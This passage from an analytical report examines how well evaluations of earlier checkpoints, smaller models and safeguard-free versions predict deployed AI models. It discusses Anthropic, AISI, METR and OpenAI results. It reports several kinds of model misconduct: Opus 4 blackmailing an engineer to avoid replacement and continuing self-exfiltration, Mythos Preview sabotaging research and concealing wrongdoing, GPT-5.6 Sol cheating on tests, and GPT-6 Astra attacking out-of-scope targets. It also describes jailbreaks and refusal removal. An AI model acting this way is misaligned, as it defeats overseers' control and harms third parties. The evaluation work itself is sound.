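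Anthropic's belief is plausible, given how far compliance with harmful prompts had fallen. But if obedience to such prompts explained most but not all of the behaviour Apollo saw, the sham-products test can't show whether the rest remained. Anthropic also wanted to release the model, and it relied on its own judgement to answer an outside tester's warning. Rerunning Apollo's tests would have shown directly whether the behaviour remained.

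Some of the worrying behaviour did carry over to the final model. When Opus 4 believed it had already started copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this, and Anthropic added targeted training so late that the behaviour was still largely present at release. In another test, the model learned from a fictional company's emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model no other way to avoid replacement.

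Apollo's judgement that the snapshot lacked the skill to do catastrophic damage also fits what Anthropic found later. When Anthropic told the model to complete a harmless task while secretly doing something harmful, it could do both, but the harmful part was always obvious to the monitor.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one checkpoint before the announcement and a newer one afterwards. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps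 on average. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a result of 6 of 10 for the newer checkpoint. Anthropic rolled this checkpoint out to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so people outside the company were using a model that had the same name as the one in AISI's first report but did better.

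The success rate doubled, but ten attempts is a small sample. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. There were nine successes in 20 attempts. If the checkpoints were equally good, those nine successes could have fallen on any of the 20 attempts with equal probability. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine attempts out of 20, and in 62,120 of them the split between the two checkpoints is at least as uneven as three and six. The two-sided p-value is therefore

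62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two equally good checkpoints would differ by this much more than a third of the time.

This doesn't show that the two checkpoints were equally good. A 95% interval for the difference in their true success rates runs from about 12 points in favour of the earlier checkpoint to 60 points in favour of the newer one. AISI would have needed more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in success rate from 30% to 60%.

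AISI's second network simulation, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint could not complete it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier one also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for this simulation alone. An exact test that pools successes across both simulations, but compares the checkpoints only within each, gives about 0.07. The newer checkpoint is probably better, as AISI believes, but this evidence is not conclusive.

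An auditor may care less about the average improvement than about the result on Cooling Tower. Anyone who had concluded in April that Mythos Preview could not complete the simulation would have been wrong by May, whether because later training improved the model or because the earlier checkpoint had failed by chance. AISI had noted that the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so its failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

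*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of how often a model continues an attempt to compromise research. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its output didn't match its written reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Testers would need more than 500 trials of each checkpoint to tell rates of 12% and 7% apart reliably.

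Some behaviour is too rare for this kind of test. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that earlier versions of the model covered up their own wrongdoing. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and none involving the final version. To be 95% confident that the final version's rate was below one in a million, Anthropic would need to find no cases in about three million transcripts from that version.

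Mythos Preview also shows that an early checkpoint can itself be a deployed model. Anthropic says in the system card that it gave staff access to an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour alignment review. An auditor asking whether Anthropic's staff were at risk in March would have needed results from that early version. The final model would have been a substitute, and testing it would have understated the early version's rare misconduct.

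### What the system cards of 2026 disclose

The card for Mythos Preview lists which version was used for each kind of test. The default is the final snapshot, as with Mythos 5.1. For automated tests of chemical and biological skills, Anthropic ran several snapshots, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score. Similarly, for Opus 4, it sent its decision-makers the scores of every snapshot. Using the highest score is cautious because the final model may happen to do worse on a particular test than an earlier version did.

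The slower tests used an earlier snapshot because, according to Anthropic, they take too long to run on the final version. These tests were red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves people's work. Anthropic chose the snapshot using automated tests and its knowledge of how the snapshots differed. It says that comparing automated scores gave it confidence that the earlier snapshot had "comparable risk-relevant capabilities" to the released model.

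An auditor would have to make this inference, and Anthropic deserves credit for stating it openly in the card. The inference also matters to the card's conclusions. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview could not give the kind of help needed to create a novel weapon, citing experts' criticism of the earlier snapshot's scientific judgement and a trial in which no participant using that snapshot produced a plan without critical flaws.

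The automated comparison is weaker support than it may seem. Anthropic writes elsewhere in the same card that the model saturates many of its most concrete and objectively scored tests. Two snapshots that both score close to the maximum will look comparable even if one is clearly better. The experts found weaknesses in planning and in telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones, and an automated test of knowledge might not detect an improvement in either. Anthropic could strengthen the argument by publishing both snapshots' scores on tests that neither saturates, and by having a few of the same experts repeat part of their work on the final model.

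METR found that further incremental development of OpenAI models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from a model copying itself and operating independently. It argued that this conclusion still held for GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because nothing critical to those risks had changed in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to act on. METR also measured the new model's time horizon, estimating that it succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take skilled humans 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

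The argument about training and the measurement support each other. METR can't watch OpenAI train a model, so it presumably relied on the company for some of its information about the changes. A large hidden change would probably have caused a jump in the time horizon, and METR found the result was on trend. But the top of the range for that result is more than four times the bottom, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

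OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and an altered version (METR, 2026), so METR did not need to infer anything from an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve what METR published.

In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reports how well Mythos 5 resists malicious attacks when working as an agent, and applies the result "by extension" to Fable 5. If the two models share weights, as Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 do, extending the result needs no margin, though their safeguards may differ.

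### Which claims survived

| Claim based on the earlier checkpoint | Evidence from the later model | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| o3 can solve 76% of ARC-AGI-1 | 41% and 53%, with less computation | Not for the released product |
| Opus 4 deceives at very high rates | Anthropic's similar tests put it close to other deployed models; no rerun of Apollo's tests | Probably not |
| Opus 4 carries on with an escape attempt that it believes is under way | Behaviour largely present at release | Yes |
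| Mythos Preview can complete The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts | Yes |
| Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| Mythos Preview continues research sabotage more often than Opus 4.6 | 7% against 3% | Yes, at a lower rate |

METR's result for o1 is missing from the table because its evaluation had no counterpart on the released model.

In AISI's tests, the later model succeeded where the earlier checkpoint had succeeded and also where it had failed, as expected when later training adds skill. The o3 scores are a reason not to treat this as a rule. A developer can release a weaker or cheaper version than the one it showed first, so the released model may do worse even at tasks the first version was shown to do.

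How well a checkpoint's behaviour matched the released model's depended on whether the developer had tried to change it. Anthropic worked hard to reduce obedience to harmful prompts, and the released Opus 4 was very different from earlier checkpoints in that respect. Anthropic did little about continued escape attempts until the end, and they persisted. An auditor with a bad result from a checkpoint should therefore ask what the developer did about it, when, and whether anyone repeated the test. An auditor with a good result has no such history to examine, because nobody was trying to preserve that specific behaviour.

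An auditor can't use these cases to set a margin for the next model. They became public because a developer or tester thought the difference worth reporting, and checkpoints almost identical to the final model would attract less notice. The tests also measured different things on different scales. The best source for a margin would be the developers' records. Anthropic ran most of its automated tests on every snapshot of Opus 4, so it has many of the paired scores an auditor would need.

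## Smaller and older models

The final version of a model usually differs from its last checkpoint by a few weeks of training. A smaller model may have been trained with a thousandth of the deployed model's computation, and an older one may differ from the deployed model in both data and design. The gap G can be very large in these cases, so an auditor has to estimate it. For small models, the auditor can fit a curve to a series of them. For older models, the auditor needs a direct comparison or a trend across releases.

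### How developers predict a large model from small ones

Developers make such predictions for their own planning, because a large training run costs too much to repeat. They begin by training a series of small models on the same data, each with more computation than the one before. They measure each model's loss, a number that shows how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, and fit a curve to the results, usually

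L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and a, b and c come from the fit. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, a sets how much loss there is above c, and b sets how fast that extra loss shrinks as computation increases.

Suppose four models use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation and have losses of 2.00, 1.79, 1.63 and 1.50. A curve with a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 1 fits them. It predicts a loss of 1 + 0.25, or 1.25, for a model that uses a million units.

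To compare the large model with a threshold, the developer needs a second curve that converts loss into a task score. The developer plots each small model's score against its loss, fits a curve (often S-shaped), and reads off the score at a loss of 1.25.

That second curve is often hard to fit. If all four small models score below 2%, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply around a loss of 1.4 fits the data, and so does one that rises around 1.1. The first predicts that the large model will solve nearly every task, and the second that it will solve almost none. Testing more small models of the same size wouldn't show which curve is right. This is a serious problem for an inability claim, because small models often entirely lack the dangerous skills an auditor cares about.

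### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success of the method. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It registered these predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The GPT-4 Technical Report shows a close match for the third-easiest group and says the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

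To make the small models' scores usable, OpenAI had each model attempt each problem many times and averaged the logarithm of its success rate. A rise from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. This works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, and OpenAI restricted the forecast to those. The forecast therefore predicted how much more reliably GPT-4 would do things that small models could already do occasionally.

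GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task, hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, but is also told how the bet turned out. Larger models had become worse at this because they judged the decision by its outcome, yet GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. A prediction based on the trend would have been too low, and if the task had measured a dangerous skill, it would have underestimated the danger.

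### How often such predictions hold

Later research suggests that accurate forecasts of task scores are less common than GPT-4's results might imply. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores vary with pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation, scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Some of the others may follow a more complicated curve that a developer could still use for forecasts. But Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend, so an auditor can't assume that a curve from one set-up applies to another.

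An auditor who receives a developer's fit also needs to know how the developer made it. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results. The choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each alter the conclusion. The auditor can check the forecast by leaving out the largest of the small models, predicting its score from the rest, and measuring the error. A large error would be a reason to reject the forecast, but a small one would support it less than it seems to, because the deployed model may be hundreds of times larger than the one left out.

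Part of the irregularity comes from scoring. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and the steps are independent. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task about 12% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. The underlying skill improves gradually, but the score stays near zero and then rises quickly. Scoring each step separately would reveal the improvement earlier. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), well-chosen measures remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. On some tasks models get worse as they grow, and on others they get worse and then better.

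The same paper describes a more encouraging result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss have similar capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ, provided they learned from the same data. This supports using a series of models that a developer trained for the purpose. It gives less support to using a company's cheaper product as a stand-in for its flagship, since the developer may have trained the two on different data.

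Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on OpenAI's published loss figures, Mowshowitz observes that the company's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer. If so, a forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have put GPT-5.2 at roughly GPT-4's level.

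The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on a small amount of text. Loss has also started to fall again since GPT-5.3, so it may track progress better now than it did in 2024. But forecasting a model that will go through heavy post-training still requires small models that have gone through it too. Their results may still be misleading, because a small model may be too weak to learn from the problems used to train the larger one.

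A model's test results also depend on how much it can reason at run time. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. A much lower limit would have understated the model's ability. A small model that loses track of its task after a few thousand tokens can't show how much a larger one would gain from millions.

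### "No more capable than a model already judged safe"

When the substitute is an older model, an auditor can try to avoid forecasting. The auditor can argue that the new model is below a threshold because testers judged the older model to be below it and the new model is no more capable in any relevant skill. If the comparison is right, G is zero or negative and the auditor needs no margin. Developers reason similarly when their frameworks let them skip a full retest.

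Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one exactly. METR points out that the errors in its time-horizon estimates are highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model. When it removed seven faulty tasks, the estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%, so the ratio between them hardly changed. An auditor may therefore be fairly confident that a new model is about as capable as an old one while being unsure how capable either is.

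A new model can have a skill that an older model lacks, even if their average performance is the same. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A new model with the same time horizon might always succeed at a different third.

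The judgement about the older model may also be out of date. If that model would perform much better with today's tools and harnesses, it might no longer count as below the threshold, and matching it would not show that another model is below the threshold.

A further problem is that small differences can add up when auditors repeat the argument for each new release. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon 18% longer than GPT-5's (2 hours 42 minutes against 2 hours 17 minutes). An auditor could reasonably call that a small step, but ten steps of that size would multiply the time horizon by more than five. Auditors can avoid this by always comparing new models with the one that testers fully examined, rather than with the most recent release to pass.

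In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR defined "incremental development" as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in architecture or in what the model could act on. It later acknowledged that this definition was circular. Nobody can tell in advance whether the next model will meet a condition about its own capabilities, so a forecast limited to models that meet it is of little use for predicting what comes next. METR now prefers to define incremental development by its inputs, such as six months of work or a given increase in computation.

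### METR's six-month forecast from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max uses the tested model as a substitute for models OpenAI might build in the next six months. METR considered the same two dangers as it had for GPT-5. One was a model operating independently, and the other was automated AI research, which METR defined as making AI researchers more than ten times faster. It concluded that neither was likely in that period if existing trends continued.

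The argument holds only if METR's measurement of the starting model is roughly right. METR looked for reasons it might have underestimated the model, including hidden ability, a harness that could have been better, and faulty tasks. It also sent OpenAI questions. OpenAI answered that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities, had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, and had told METR about any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these answers were true without verifying them.

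The forecast also depends on time horizons continuing to grow at roughly their past rate. METR drew thousands of plausible combinations of starting horizon and growth rate from its data, projected each forward, and took the 97.5th percentile. To allow for models that OpenAI might already be using internally, METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as though it had existed 60 days earlier. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable calculations would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper bound.

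Finally, a model with a time horizon below 20 hours must be unable to cause either harm. METR reasoned that a tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation, because checking an AI's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. It also noted that agents do worse in messy real situations than on its tests. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

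The margin was large. From 2 hours 42 minutes, the worst case allows for roughly fivefold growth, and the 20-hour bound for more than sevenfold. Simple arithmetic shows what different trends would use up. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then after six months it has grown by a factor of

2^(6/d)

METR had found a doubling time of four months for recent models, which makes the factor 2^1.5, or about 2.8. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated doubling times of 196.5 days for all models since 2019, 130.8 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The table applies each rate to METR's central estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and to the top of its 95% interval.

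| Doubling time | Growth in six months | From 2 h 42 min | From 5 h 50 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 1.9 times | 5 hours | 11 hours |
| 130.8 days | 2.6 times | 7 hours | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 hours | 16.5 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 11 hours | 24 hours |

From the central estimate, every rate stays within METR's worst case. If we add the 60 days for internal models, the fastest rate gives almost 18 hours, which exceeds the worst case but not the 20-hour bound. If the starting point is also at the top of its interval, the result exceeds that bound too. METR counted as failures 14 runs in which the model had cheated. Counting them as successes and dropping the seven faulty tasks would have raised the estimate to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. From that upper limit, even the four-month trend would reach 49 hours. METR had good reason to count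 cheating as failure, but the difference shows that much of the margin depends on getting the first measurement right.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a month after the report. akimakimov's personal newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, which follows METR's figures, gives the model a time horizon of 394 minutes. That is 2.4 times the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and most of the growth that the four-month trend allowed for half a year. Some of the increase may come from METR's new set of tasks. GPT-5.2 was still well below the worst case.

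The newsletter's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 56 days after GPT-5.2, is 14 hours 30 minutes. This doesn't contradict METR's forecast, which covered only OpenAI, but an auditor who had applied its 13-hour worst case to Anthropic would have seen it exceeded within three months. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated recent figures by up to about a fifth, which may bring Opus 4.6 back under 13 hours. Opus 4.6 is under the 20-hour bound with or without the correction.

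### Why one successor may not follow the trend

A trend line describes the average across many releases, and individual models fall above or below it. According to the newsletter, Opus 4.6's time horizon was 1.95 times what an exponential fit to all the data predicted, which is still normal variation at 1.43 standard deviations. If those figures are right and the deviations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one model in 20 would be more than 2.2 times above the line. An auditor making a claim about a particular successor should allow for this variation as well as for growth. If time horizons double every four months, growth alone gives a factor of 2.8 over six months, and allowing for both gives a factor of about six.

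Some of this scatter is measurement error, and some reflects real differences between models. A developer may have found a better training method or spent much more on computation. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend for either reason, and it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

The trend can change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic was, by October 2026, improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a time horizon that had been doubling every four months began doubling every two, it would grow eightfold in six months.

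A rate of progress measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other skills may not have accelerated in the same way. An auditor concerned with biological weapons therefore can't assume that METR's rate, which comes mainly from software tasks, applies to them.

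Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, partly from OpenAI's internal data, that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. By that estimate, the agents still failed more than half the time in October on tasks far shorter than the time horizons on METR's chart.

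Naam is probably right that the chart is a poor guide to everyday research work, but overestimating a model is the safer error when the claim is that it can't do something. METR also relied on the same difference between tests and real work when it judged the danger to be low. The difference may be smaller for some harmful tasks. An agent attacking a computer network often finds out immediately whether a step worked, much as it does in METR's tests. OpenAI's figures vary widely by type of work, from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the software that serves models to users.

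### Measuring the model at the start of the forecast

Every forecast of this kind multiplies a measured starting point by a growth factor. If testers know only that a model's time horizon is at least 16 hours, multiplying by 2.8 gives a lower bound of about 45 hours, but a claim that a model can't do something requires an upper bound.

METR was already close to this limit in 2025. To find the longest time horizon its tasks could measure, it calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best model's result on each task. This was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR's 20-hour bound was therefore longer than the tests could confirm. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It also hadn't published time horizons for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so nobody could use those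 models as a starting point.

Below that ceiling, the measurements were still rough. METR said in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often made an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50% time horizons by up to 35%. Longer tasks are slow to build and to test on people. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its September release and tested it on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess.

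METR extended its measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research, and in the rest of the title they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information and reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

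This gives auditors a starting point again, though an uncertain one. If a working week is 40 hours and the old factor of two still applies, the true figure could be from 20 to 80 hours. After six months of growth at the reported rate, the range would be about 63 to 254 hours. The human times for the longest tasks are also estimates, and an error in them would carry over into the forecast. METR's argument of November 2025 no longer applies to such models, because they are beyond the 20 hours that METR treated as safe. Exceeding that limit doesn't make them dangerous, but a claim that they are safe needs a different basis.

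The new tests have the opposite problem on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are evidence that today's public models lack some skills that AI research needs. They are weak evidence about the next model, for the same reason that small models' near-zero scores are. When every model scores zero, the scores can't show whether the next one will succeed.

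## Versions of the model altered for testing

A version altered for testing can be as large as the deployed model and almost as new, because the developer makes it from the same weights or from a late checkpoint. Usually the developer has removed protections that would interfere with the test. Switching off only the classifiers leaves the weights unchanged, so the tested model is still the deployed one, but training the refusals out changes the weights and makes the tested model a substitute.

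### What a test without safeguards measures

Refusals can hide a skill completely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. They then trained a copy to answer and to be better at biology, and it scored above the expert level of about 20%.

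Partial refusals are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives two scores for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. It scored 65% if refusals count as wrong and 83.8% if they count as right. OpenAI's warning level for this test is 80%, so the way testers count refusals decides which side of it the model falls on. If GPT-5.4 had done as well on the 18.8% of questions it refused as on the rest, its score would have been

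65 / (100 − 18.8) ≈ 80%

which is almost exactly the warning level.

An auditor can count every refusal as a success to get an upper limit on what the model would have scored if it had answered every question. This doesn't require an altered version. But if the model refuses every question, the limit is 100% and the auditor learns nothing from it, so the auditor needs a version altered to answer.

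Determined users sometimes get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many different requests, and tried the best one on GPT-5.6 Sol. With its blocking system off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The 83.0% is roughly the share of these tasks an attacker could get the model to solve if the blocking failed completely. The 0% applies only to an attack that OpenAI already knew about.

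### When the altered version sets an upper limit

If a helpful-only version can't do a dangerous task even with good elicitation, a customer probably can't get the deployed model to do it either, because the deployed model is much the same model with refusals and filters added. This reasoning assumes that the altered version is at least as skilled as the deployed model. Removing refusals can make the model less skilled, because the extra training changes weights that the model also uses for other things.

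Wallace and colleagues avoided much of this loss of capability by adjusting the training. Their copy refused almost nothing and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A version that a developer makes in a hurry may perform worse.

An auditor can check whether the helpful-only version lost ability when it was altered by giving it and the deployed model harmless problems that neither refuses. Suppose the deployed model solves 60% of them and the helpful-only version solves 54%. The helpful-only version then scores 46% on hazardous problems, below the threshold of 50%. If the alteration lowered that score by 6 points too, the deployed model's weights could reach 52%, and the claim that the model cannot reach the threshold would fail.

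A simple precaution is to test both versions and use the higher score, as Anthropic did with its snapshots. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which apparently had its guardrails removed. OpenAI's summary gives the strongest result from any of these versions on each of the main biology benchmarks.

For someone who has the weights, the helpful-only score is closer to a minimum than an upper limit. They could also train the model further on hazardous material, and the resulting copy might be better at the dangerous task than any version the auditor tested. The auditor therefore has to specify what level of access the estimate assumes.

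### METR's two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR had both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a railfree version. METR began measuring the model's time horizon but found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

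| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It also did not say which version produced them, so readers can't use them to compare the final checkpoint with the railfree version. Any difference in skill between the two would probably be small compared with the more than twentyfold difference between the top and bottom rows.

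METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on either version's time horizon. METR therefore relied partly on the developer's own results, as it might have done without access to the final weights.

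METR also concluded that the model had some openly undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It based this on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI had reported to it. The missing detail about versions matters more for this conclusion, because removing guardrails is meant to change how a model behaves. If the final checkpoint cheated, that would be direct evidence that the released model cheats, at least under METR's prompts and task instructions, but cheating by a railfree version would be weak evidence. METR notes that prompts and task instructions can both affect how often a model cheats.

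### Results that don't describe the public product

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested it in simulations with the cyber classifiers off. Some runs involved supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, although the targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

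AISI's 29.2% result is evidence of what Astra may do when no filter stops it, though the model may have noticed that it was in a simulation. It is not the rate at which the public version attacks software, because customers use Astra behind classifiers that OpenAI designed to block this activity. Nobody can work out the public rate from OpenAI's published refusal rates either. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these tests measure how the model responds to users who ask for forbidden help, and nobody asked for the attacks in AISI's simulations.

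A similar question arose in December, after GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. That reply is a fair answer about what an ordinary customer can do with the product. It would weaken the finding about capability only if the model also lost skill before release, and stricter safeguards are not evidence of that. AISI has said it wants to test models under conditions that reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

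### OpenAI's stand-in for a hostile copy

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone who downloads an open model can train out its refusals, and the developer can't run filters on other people's computers. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, criticise the developers of earlier open models for estimating harm from how often the released version refuses. The refusal rate is weak evidence of how harmful the model could become after an attacker alters it.

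The researchers altered copies of the model as an attacker might. One copy no longer refused requests, and others also had extra training in biology or hacking. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers compared each hostile copy with o3, an older model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. A copy no more capable than o3 would also be below High. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the biology copy with a helpful-only o3 so that refusals wouldn't lower o3's scores. For hacking, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

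On OpenAI's own biology tests, the hostile copy scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It still scored below the expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this.

The training made little difference to hacking performance. Scores on the hardest challenges rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. In biology, most of the gain had come from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and browsing seldom helped with them. An altered version is therefore most informative in fields where the original model refuses, and may add little elsewhere.

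OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

OpenAI was well placed to do this work because few attackers have its training methods, but its best attempt sets only a lower limit on what the most capable attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, that their harness was fairly simple, and that someone might gain more by adding back hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. They looked for signs of this last effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology-related pretraining data, and found similar performance. They also altered a near-final checkpoint, which served as a substitute for an altered version of the final model.

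### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

METR (2025) and other outside experts reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The first results the reviewers saw came from a fine-tuned o4-mini, so they had to judge the method partly from another substitute model.

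METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It later judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six. One concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran it on all the models.

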